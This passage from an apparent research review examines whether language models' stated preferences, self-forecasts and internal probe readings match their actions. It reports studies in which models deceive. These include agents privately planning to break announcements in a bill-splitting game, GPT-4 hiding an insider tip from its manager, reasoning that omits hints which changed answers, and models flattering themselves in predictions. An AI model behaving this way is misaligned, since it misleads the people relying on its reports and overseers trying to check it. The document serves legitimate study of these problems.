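As in the umbrella example, a choice also depends on beliefs about the case. A model that ranks truthfulness first may still leave a lie uncorrected in a dilemma because it believes the truth would certainly lead to someone's death. The ranking studies don't measure how likely models think each consequence is, so they can't distinguish this belief from a change of priorities.

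In clinical experiments by Yamin and colleagues, models reported a probability of illness for each patient. The researchers inferred which costs for errors and deferrals best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the model what costs it was using. The stated costs, combined with the reported probabilities, matched the models' decisions in 24 to 60% of cases, compared with 61 to 82% for the inferred costs. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Llama's stated costs did almost as well as the inferred ones (60.4% against 61.3%) when it gave them for a specific patient. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had by far the largest gap, 28% against 82%, which is hard to explain by fitting.

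A model that says "I put privacy before convenience" expresses a belief about itself. If its choices favor convenience over privacy, the statement is wrong, much as a wrong prediction of its own behavior would be. The model may not have access to whatever drives its choices, in which case it was guessing or repeating what a good assistant would say.

A model may also have no settled preference to report. Xu and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave near-random pairs of answers while assigning similar probabilities to the options in both questions. They take this to mean that the models lack strong beliefs. A model split almost evenly between competing and co-operating will pick one for the abstract question and may pick the other for the summer camp question. Neither answer misreports a preference, though "it depends" would have been more accurate.

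Researchers can check whether a model's stated answer is settled by repeating the question in other forms before comparing the answer with the model's choices. Slama and colleagues asked models to rank the recipients directly and to compare them in pairs, and the two resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. If a model passes such a check, its answer is settled, at least on that topic, and indecision can't explain choices that go against it.

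Xu and colleagues also argue that training base models into assistants makes the inconsistency worse, but their evidence partly reflects how they measured it. Their score for matching probabilities fell after this training, from 0.97 to 0.73 in Mistral 7B. A model that gives every answer equal probability gets a perfect score, so the score can fall simply because a model has become more decisive. The share of matching answers rose in three of the five models they tested before and after training, stayed about the same in one and fell clearly only in ChatGLM3.

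## Models predicting or announcing their own actions

A model's forecast of its own behavior is easier to check than a general claim that it values honesty. If a model says it would give in to a pushy user three times in ten, researchers can count how often it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) collected such forecasts for nine evaluations. These cover discrimination, exam performance, sycophancy, picking wrong answers that earn more points, misusing forbidden tools, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar acts, and two behaviors of an airline service agent (breaking company policy and passing customers to a human). They tested twelve entries, made up of six smaller models and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three with and without reasoning.

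### One forecast and its controls

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects. When it is right, the user insists that another option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer in each subject. In a separate prompt, the model reads a description of this situation and predicts how many times out of 100 it would switch in each subject.

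The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects. If a model gives way in 10%, 30% and 50% of cases in three subjects, predictions of 5%, 10% and 15% get a perfect score of 1, even though they are too low. Llama 3.3 70B scores zero because it predicted 0% for every subject, which gives no indication of where it is more likely to give way.

Blandfort and Pawar then showed the model the exact exam questions and the user's objections, and asked it to predict its response to each. In another version, they asked the same thing about capable AI agents in general. They also tried predicting each model's rates from the other models' answers about themselves, and from how the other models behaved in each subject.

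| Source of the prediction | Sycophancy | Average over the evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model asked about itself, from a description | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, with the exact test items | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Other models asked about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.43 | +0.35 |
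| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.67 | +0.53 |

The controls give reason to doubt that the +0.37 for sycophancy reflects self-knowledge. The model did no worse when the question wasn't about it, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. A woman who predicts that she will carry an umbrella more often in November than in July will probably be right, but so would a stranger. A model's report can likewise agree with its behaviour because its training data included a lot of text about how AI assistants behave. Most of the studies of stated preferences in the previous section don't control for this.

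A more direct check compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour. With the exact test items, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

The bottom row of the table is not a fair competitor for the rest, because it uses real measurements from the same test. Its purpose is to show how much of a model's behaviour is shared with other models. If the others' average correlates with a model's rates at *r*, and measurement noise would hold even a perfect predictor to *c*, the share specific to that model is

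1 − (*r*/*c*)².

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. For exam performance it was only about 4%, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure of self-knowledge there means little. For the airline agent's policy violations it was about 97%, but models' reports on themselves scored only +0.01. Those scores are limited evidence of poor self-knowledge, because each rests on only seven test conditions and the model had to predict a long conversation from a description of how it starts.

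The discrimination evaluation is a better test because each case is a single decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model. With the exact test items, the question about the model itself and the question about AI agents in general both scored +0.26. These answers may reflect a little self-knowledge, because they still carried some information after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.15). However, a model that read the cases more perceptively than the others would produce the same result.

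Larger models were not clearly better at reporting on themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher than smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

### A flattering answer

The one consistent effect of the words "would you" was that models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. With the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. On exam performance, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves.

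Models' predictions about themselves, though lower, were sometimes more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. In the evaluation where wrong answers earn more points, which contributes the most to the 15-point average, their predictions about themselves were on average 2 points too low, while those about agents in general were 31 points too high. For misusing forbidden tools, both were far too low, by 42 and 35 points respectively. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about agents in general because the answers are less biased. They are less biased because some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out, but the typical error was slightly larger (27 points against 25).

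The low figures seem partly due to models answering "would you?" with a policy ("I would not") but answering the general question with an estimate of frequency. In one experiment, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers to the general question. When the prompt spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer to gain points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero.

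In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models committed to following the rules before each scenario, and a judge rated their commitments between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5 on average. Under pressure, the models then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because every run began with a promise, the promises could not be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

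### Evidence of self-knowledge

The best-known evidence that models can predict their own behaviour comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one model to predict simple properties of its own responses, such as the second word. They trained a different model to predict the same properties of the first model's responses, using the same record of its behaviour. The first model was correct 48.5% of the time and the second 31.8%. The researchers took the difference as a sign that the first model had access to information the record didn't contain. The method failed on long responses, and the first model had no advantage on sycophancy (74.5% against 76.5%).

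*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in the comparison. Two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict its own outputs better than the other does without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later finding that models predict similar models better, and that a model predicts itself no better than one would expect given that it is most similar to itself.

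Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models. Accuracy on single prompts rose sharply, from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, but that model's forecasts of its behaviour across situations barely moved (from +0.18 to +0.19). So the skill that Binder and colleagues trained is real, but it doesn't carry over to the kind of question a developer would want to ask. The rerun compares each model with itself before training and not with a second model, so it leaves open whether the skill involves any privileged access. (Training models on their own behavioural record has a further problem, which is that it also changes their behaviour.)

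Other evidence is less vulnerable to the objection about general knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained two models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for each attribute. In separate sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute, and the reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Nobody could guess random weights from knowing how AI assistants usually behave, and untrained models' reports had almost no relation to them (0.10 and −0.01). The models may still have been recalling a fact about themselves that the training stored, without observing how they decide. That distinction matters less to a developer, since the reports would be informative either way.

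Models can also report that training has made them harmful. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or false trivia, sometimes makes it harmful much more widely. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tested 15 models, including some made harmful in this way and some later realigned, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the harm that models said they intended and the harm in their answers. General knowledge about AI assistants can't explain this correlation, because it would lead every model to give the same report. But a model that gives harmful answers to most questions may also give a harmful answer when asked about its intentions, in which case its report is another example of the behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found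 that self-reports didn't match behaviour for some kinds of training data.

### When the model can see what it said

When a model's statements predict its actions, the statements are often still in its context. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions, such as playing a card game cautiously, and then had them do the task in the same conversation. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average. Answers to broad personality questions barely predicted behaviour.

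When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the relationship between models' answers and their behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, so a questionnaire in the same conversation as the task partly creates the behaviour it predicts. The relationship remained for honesty and implicit bias, but for implicit bias it was reversed. In the shared conversations, a model gave more stereotyped responses when it had reported a stronger intention to avoid bias (a correlation of −0.59). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, a single model's personality-style ratings can also be inversely related to its behaviour across conversations.

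### Playing someone else

Social scientists sometimes use models to simulate people. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the trust game to test whether a model playing a character behaves as it says such a character would. In this game, a player receives $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return.

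Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B first predicted how groups of people, divided by traits such as age or political views, would rank in trust. The models then played a trust game as 50 invented people, and the researchers ranked the same groups by the amount sent. The median rank correlation between the predicted and observed rankings was 0.40 to 0.50 when the prediction question included the rules of the game, and 0.49 to 0.80 when it left them out.

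Putting a model's own stated beliefs into the role-playing prompt raised the correlation between those beliefs and its play from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it to about zero for Gemma. Mannekote and colleagues also supplied altered beliefs, but even when these differed only slightly from the model's own, their correlation with its play was only 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08 for the three models. So stating in the prompt that older people are more generous, for example, won't reliably make a model play them that way.

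These correlations are rough. Some attributes divide people into only two groups, so the correlation can only be +1 or −1, and with 50 players the order of similar averages is partly luck. A second experiment avoids the problem by asking a model to forecast its own moves against a partner who always returns a fixed sum. Forecasts generally became less accurate the further ahead the model had to predict, up to six rounds. All three models date from 2024 and answer without extended reasoning, though Mannekote and colleagues suggest that such reasoning might help.

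### Planned deception and changes of mind

A model that announces its next move is stating an intention more than making a prediction, and it can usually carry out that intention if it tries. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models wrote a plan before bidding in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. When a plan named a sum, the bid matched it almost perfectly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). The models bid badly because they chose bad plans, especially ones that ignored the item's value.

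An agent may announce one action to an audience and take another, and the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent intended it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) couldn't address intention because it assigned announcements to models and measured how often they departed from them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the models write their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents privately stated a plan, took turns announcing a move, heard the others' announcements and then chose a move. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

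In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. If an agent privately plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one, it planned to deceive. If it both planned and announced the cheap dish but then orders the expensive one, it changed its mind after the announcement.

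Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. In over 96% of those cases, the agent had already planned this privately. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, also nearly always by plan, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. This earned each of them 2.99 points a round, compared with 2.00 for each GPT-5.2 agent. Counting broken announcements would make the two models look about equally deceptive, although only GPT-5.2's behaviour resembles cheating.

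How often models broke their announcements also depended heavily on the game. Claude broke none in a game that rewards matching the others' effort, but 61.9% in one where everyone loses unless a single player volunteers at its own expense. GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the volunteer game were mostly changes of mind, and only 4.5% were planned. Many of these changes may be sensible, since an agent that has just heard someone else volunteer has a good reason not to.

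Agents sometimes became more truthful by changing their announcements rather than their actions. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner game together, they ordered the expensive dish throughout. At first they mostly announced the cheap one, but within a few rounds they all announced the expensive one.

The design makes planned deception easier to find. The private prompt tells the agent to maximise its own outcome and asks separately what it will do and what it will say, which hints that the two may differ. The final prompt then repeats the plan, so the agent can see its own words, as in the shared conversations that Kocielnik and colleagues tested. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation, because the private plan is also text that the model wrote and may not reflect the process that produced the move. If a model intended to deceive but left that out of its plan,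 the test would record a change of mind.

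## Internal states compared with reports and actions

An agent's private plan is text the model wrote, so it may leave out whatever produced the action. Researchers can instead use a probe to read the network's activations, then compare what the internal state contains with what the model reports and does.

### Training and testing a probe

A researcher can test whether a model playing the map game keeps track of the key by labeling the model's saved activations "key" or "no key" from the game's records, fitting a probe to most of the examples and scoring it on the rest.

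A probe's score is misleading if the probe has already seen near copies of the test examples. Okcu and colleagues therefore put every occurrence of a given situation (the same position, key and door) on one side of the split. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares a probe's reading of cause and effect with the model's yes-or-no answer, keeps each question on the same side as its reversed version. It also fits a probe to shuffled labels, and that probe should score no better than chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another check, which gives each word a random label. If a probe learns those labels, it is probably memorising words, and its success on the real labels means little.

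Probe accuracy also has to be compared with chance. In the map game, before gpt-oss-20b (an open-weight model from OpenAI) had begun to reason, probes got the key right every time in situations they hadn't seen. They got the exact position right only 34.8% of the time, but guessing among the 39 possible positions would be right 2.6% of the time.

A probe's training labels determine what it detects. Researchers train most belief probes on the true answers, but they can also train one to predict what the model is about to output, even when the model has been told to answer wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses that setting to separate what a probe can decode from what causes the model's answer.

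### Readable but perhaps unused

A long-standing objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they find. Activations retain much of the text the model has processed, because any later word might depend on it, so a probe trained on labelled examples can detect a detail that does not affect the model's next decision.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in the final layers of networks that count objects in images, a probe could read the count from the parts of the image showing objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, although the probe could barely read the count from them. How well a probe can read information therefore doesn't reliably show whether the network uses it.

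The same ambiguity arises when a model answers wrongly but a probe finds the right answer. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe found the correct value, out of about 50 possible values, on 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly. The paper takes this as evidence that the correct value was present but not used, though the probe's success shows only that it was present.

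To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. They can find a direction with a probe, then remove it and measure how much performance drops, or they can steer the model by pushing the activations along the direction. If behaviour changes in the expected way, the model probably uses the information. If nothing changes, the model may not use it, or the activations may contain another copy that the edit didn't touch.

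### Beliefs about an opponent

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu used probes to study hidden information in three games. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B and score points from a table that both can see. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds. The second is a version of poker with three players and 20 cards. In the third, The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who was bluffing.

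The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained probes on the models' activations just before each move and separately asked the models about the same hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' own estimates in four of five cases: the opponent's probabilities, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone), an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The models' estimates were more accurate for the secret word. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for that case, so they compared the activations with the network's own representations of the candidate words.

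The probes had an advantage in this comparison. Those for the simplest game learned from about 2,600 games with the answers supplied, whereas the models had to answer immediately, without examples or written reasoning. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason first, their reports were far more accurate in almost every case.

A probe might also work out the answer itself from a record of the game stored in the activations. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of simple predictor directly on the moves and payoffs. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent belonged to, while the probes did well above chance on both. The models had therefore computed something that the simple predictor couldn't extract from the raw record. But the predictor came close to the probe on the opponent's probabilities, which are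 little more than a tally of past moves.

The researchers then calculated what a player would earn by always choosing the action with the higher expected payoff under the probe's estimate of those probabilities. This player would have earned more than Llama in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded belief would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

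The 95% figure sounds worse than it is because the comparison is with the model's whole mix of actions, so even a model that put 99% probability on the better action would count as falling short. The 34.4% figure is a better guide to the size of the failure, though it is still poor.

It is less clear that the failure has much to do with beliefs. In the paper's example, A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Because the payoffs were random numbers from the same range, about half of the games should have an action like that. The models needed no belief about the opponent to play those games well, yet they must have fallen short in most of them for the overall rate to reach 95%.

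Llama 3.1 70B was also biased towards the letter A. The model often gave A more than 90% probability when A was the better action, but gave B much less when B was better. The bias stayed with the letter when the researchers swapped the labels. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and changed the model's play considerably, but didn't reliably raise its payoffs. This suggests that the model has trouble comparing payoffs, which a more accurate belief wouldn't fix. Newer models have less of this trouble. GPT-5.4 mini played almost perfectly given its reported beliefs when there were two actions, but it fell short with three.

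In the steering test, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent and checked whether its play moved closer to what it did when that belief was true. It did in about 70% of trials in the simplest game, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss-20b stayed at about chance, and so did the models in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no properly trained direction to push along. The result in the simplest game suggests that the decoded belief affects the move a little. The 70% figure may understate the effect if half of these games also had an action that was always better, since a sensible player would choose that action whatever it believed about the opponent.

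Models can also choose good actions without the belief that a probe is meant to detect. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, probes had the most difficulty telling the two types apart, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have chosen its action directly from the past moves and the payoff table.

### The value that a move gives up

Okcu and colleagues measure how far an agent acts against its own information. Their belief-action gap combines the belief about the current situation that probes decode from the model with a value for each situation, inferred from the model's moves. For each possible move, they average the value of the resulting situation over all the situations the agent might be in. The gap is the highest of these averages minus the average for the move the agent made.

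Suppose a probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 30% chance that it is in cell Y. Going up is worth 5 from X and 1 from Y, and going right is worth 2 from X and 4 from Y. On average, up is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and right is worth 2.6. The gap is 1.2 for an agent that goes right and 0 for one that goes up. An agent that knew its cell could choose up in X and right in Y, which averages 4.7, so knowing the cell would be worth another 0.9. The researchers track the value of knowing the cell separately from the gap.

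The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b through 200 games with 3,194 decisions. After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, and it also fell in situations that the probes hadn't seen in training (from 0.316 to 0.199). But the decoded belief became less precise. The position probe's accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 13.1%, and the value of knowing the true situation rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The researchers conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper.

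The blurring itself could cause some of this. In the example, if the agent still goes right but the probe now gives 60% to X and 40% to Y, up is worth 3.4 and right 2.8. The gap halves to 0.6, and the value of knowing the cell rises from 0.9 to 1.2. The agent's decision is no better, but both numbers have moved in the same direction as the measured ones. The paper's figures don't show how much of the fall comes from blurring.

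The inferred values are also unreliable. The values Okcu and colleagues fitted before reasoning predicted 29.2% of moves in new situations, and those they fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. A model will look inconsistent with its inferred preferences if those preferences describe it poorly.

In this game, the model's reports were sometimes more accurate than the probes. In 15 situations, the researchers asked the model whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. Probes of its activations from the original decision were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Sobotka and colleagues mostly found the reverse. The difference may be because walls are printed on the map, so the model can reread the map when asked about them.

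### When the choice stops changing

Okcu and colleagues measured when the model settles on a direction by cutting off its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forcing it to answer at each point and recording the probability of each direction. They call the model committed from the point after which its preferred direction never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred direction changed six times on average before commitment.

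The model usually mentions a possible move before settling on it, but it tends to settle well before it states its final choice. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning contained a clear statement of the final choice, the forced answers had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. So when the model appears to be weighing two routes, it may have already chosen one. But this can be known only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its final move more than 90% probability, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again.

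The model's preferred direction rarely changed together with what it reported about the map. Throughout the reasoning, the researchers asked it about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Only 14 of 682 changes in preferred direction came with a change in whether any of those six answers was correct. All six were correct in 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a worse one. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't misreading its surroundings, but it could still have had a false belief about something further away, such as where a corridor leads, because none of the questions covered that.

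Editing the reasoning text had a large effect on the model's choice of move. The researchers gave the model one map with part of its reasoning about a different situation, which had led to another move. The model put 60 to 67% probability on the move that fitted the inserted reasoning and 13 to 17% on its original move on that map. Adding one sentence that called the second-choice direction correct always changed the forced answer when the model gave its eventual move less than 70% probability, and changed it 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the answer in under 10% of cases.

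Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was from its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. But pushing those activations in a particular direction produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

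Okcu and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the information is unused, only that their edits couldn't use it to control the move. The edits targeted the choice, not the decoded position, key or door, so they don't test whether the beliefs in the gap calculation affect the move. The inserted sentence names a move, so its effect shows that the model follows its own text, not that it acts on a belief about the map.

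### Tools and triage

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked in the same activations for both whether a model needed a tool and whether it would call one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They then gave four small Qwen and Llama models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions.

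Probes could often detect whether the model needed the tool, especially in arithmetic, and could detect more reliably whether it was about to call one. Most mismatches occurred when the probe for need was correct but the model did the opposite. The two probes also relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the late layers at the last token, where the network produces its next word. This is roughly what one would expect if the call didn't depend on the need, so the finding restates the mismatch more than it explains it.

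Much of the mismatch isn't a serious failure. For Qwen3 8B on arithmetic, 38.2 of the 41.7 percentage points of mismatch were calculator calls on problems it could already solve, which are harmless unless calls are expensive. By this measure, never calling the tool would have been wrong on only about 14% of the problems. Llama 3.2 3B is a better example of a gap between knowledge and action, because it didn't use the calculator on 39.0% of the problems, all of which it needed help with.

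Cheng and colleagues then used the necessity probe to control the model's calls, forcing a call when the probe classified one as necessary and blocking it otherwise. On new questions, the mismatch fell by 35 to 77%. For Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, it fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, far lower than with always or never calling. Since the probe made every decision, the remaining mismatch is its error rate. The activations clearly contain useful information about difficulty, but in arithmetic so does the length of the problem. The probe may be detecting that a multiplication is long, which would not show that the model represents needing help.

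Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a large gap between Qwen 2.5 7B's internal states and its written answers. They gave the model 400 patient messages, 144 of which described something dangerous. A probe of the model's internal states separated dangerous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a random dangerous message above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. In its written answers, the model detected only 45.1% of the dangers.

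Those two percentages measure different things. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly, compared with 70% for the answers. The 45.1% also understates how well the answers did, because the researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the figure to 72.9%.

The probe could have scored well by detecting where each message came from. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, of which 132 were dangerous, while the other 200 were real messages from patient care, of which 12 were dangerous. A classifier that separated the messages only by source would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored 96% even at the first of the network's 28 layers, before most of the processing, so much of what it detects may be wording. There probably is a gap, since the model still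 missed 39 dangers under the refined search, but it is much smaller than 53 points.

Steering mostly failed here as well. The best method corrected 19 of the 79 missed dangers but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another method changed no answers, although it adjusted features strongly associated with danger.

### Which reading to call a belief

Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can extract at the point where the model chooses its move. They don't assume that the model uses this estimate, and they don't mean belief in the sense used in philosophy of mind. So when a probe's estimate is more accurate than the model's report, that alone doesn't make the estimate the model's real belief.

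A probe's accuracy is a poor test of whether it has found a model's beliefs, because beliefs can be false. A probe trained on true answers will pick out whatever in the activations best predicts the truth. If a model wrongly concludes that its opponent is bluffing, a probe trained on the opponent's real cards won't necessarily find that conclusion, and may instead find a correct estimate that the model never acted on. That estimate isn't a belief if the model doesn't use it. Experiments that plant a false fact in a model are more informative, because the supposed belief then differs from the truth.

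One weakness of the reports is that Okcu and colleagues asked their questions in separate runs, so an answer may draw on information that the model didn't use when it moved. However, a statement that stays in the context can influence what follows, as the edited reasoning did, and researchers have had much less success changing actions by editing activations.

If we follow the everyday idea that people tend to act as if their beliefs are true, we should use the word "belief" for whichever better explains the model's choices, the probe's reading or the model's own report. In most of these experiments neither explains them reliably, so the evidence supports calling the probe's reading only "available information". That information can be useful even if it isn't a belief. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a human, and a similar probe might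 find knowledge that a model denies having.

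## Information that models use but deny having

An assistant might recommend restaurants in a user's home city, then deny having access to her location when she asks how it knew where she lives. A researcher can check this denial without a probe. The software around the model may have put her city in the prompt, so the researcher changes the city, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If the recommendations change to match the new city, the model uses the location.

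Most studies of false denials vary one piece of information, check that the model's behaviour changes with it, and then ask the model whether it had the information or used it. The model can tell whether it had the information by checking the text in its context. Whether it used the information is a question of cause and effect, and the evidence comes from comparing two runs, only one of which the model sees.

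### The insider tip

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an AI investment manager in a simulated company. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and left the tip out of its report to its manager, although the prompt did not include instructions to lie.

A single false report can be an accident of sampling, since a model that puts 80% probability on the truthful answer will still give the false one about one time in five. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, therefore recreated the scenario with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each favoured the true and false answers before sampling. Each model was asked whether non-public information had reached the trading agent, called Alpha, before a merger was announced. The prompt contains the tip, so "no" is false.

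Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher, and Qwen's 13 points higher, in prompts where the manager knew only what was in the report than in prompts where she had already seen the tip. Shkolnikov takes this as evidence that the chance to mislead someone affects the answer. But Gemma's difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for positively worded questions and 8 for negatively worded ones.

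Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. The sentence about the informed manager repeats the correct answer, that the news reached Alpha before it was public, and this reminder could make any model more accurate, whoever was asking. A follow-up experiment on how the prompt describes the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

Shkolnikov also compared giving Alpha a motive to deny using a non-public source with telling it how to do so. One prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and warned that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. A second prompt added an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for denial by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the motive alone had a much weaker effect, at least in these two models.

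### Hints that change an answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test than a trading story. The researcher asks the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

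*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models. They can still do so infrequently. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, five of them written. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the option that a written hint favoured, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard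 for what counts as acknowledgement.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the standard used. Among cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, an AI judge found reasoning that depended on that opinion in 53.9%. A method that started by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" found acknowledgement in 97.3%.

A companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), used keyword searches to compare the reasoning with the answer a user would see.

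| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it (AI judge) | Reasoning mentioned it but the answer did not (keywords) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's data tags mark it as correct | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| An illicitly obtained answer key lists it | 79.4% | 62.7% |

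The columns come from different methods, so their figures don't sum. Across all six kinds of hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 55.4% of cases, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%. The keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which may appear in long reasoning for reasons unrelated to the hint.

The figure in the first row is low partly because some switches are coincidences, not caused by the hint. The sixth kind of hint only reordered the options, and models chose its target answer in 186 cases. If coincidences were equally common with the hint about an earlier conversation, they could make up 186 of its 650 cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50%.

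The models were asked to select an option, not to say what had influenced them, so a model that left a hint out of its answer did not deny it.

### Asking for the reason

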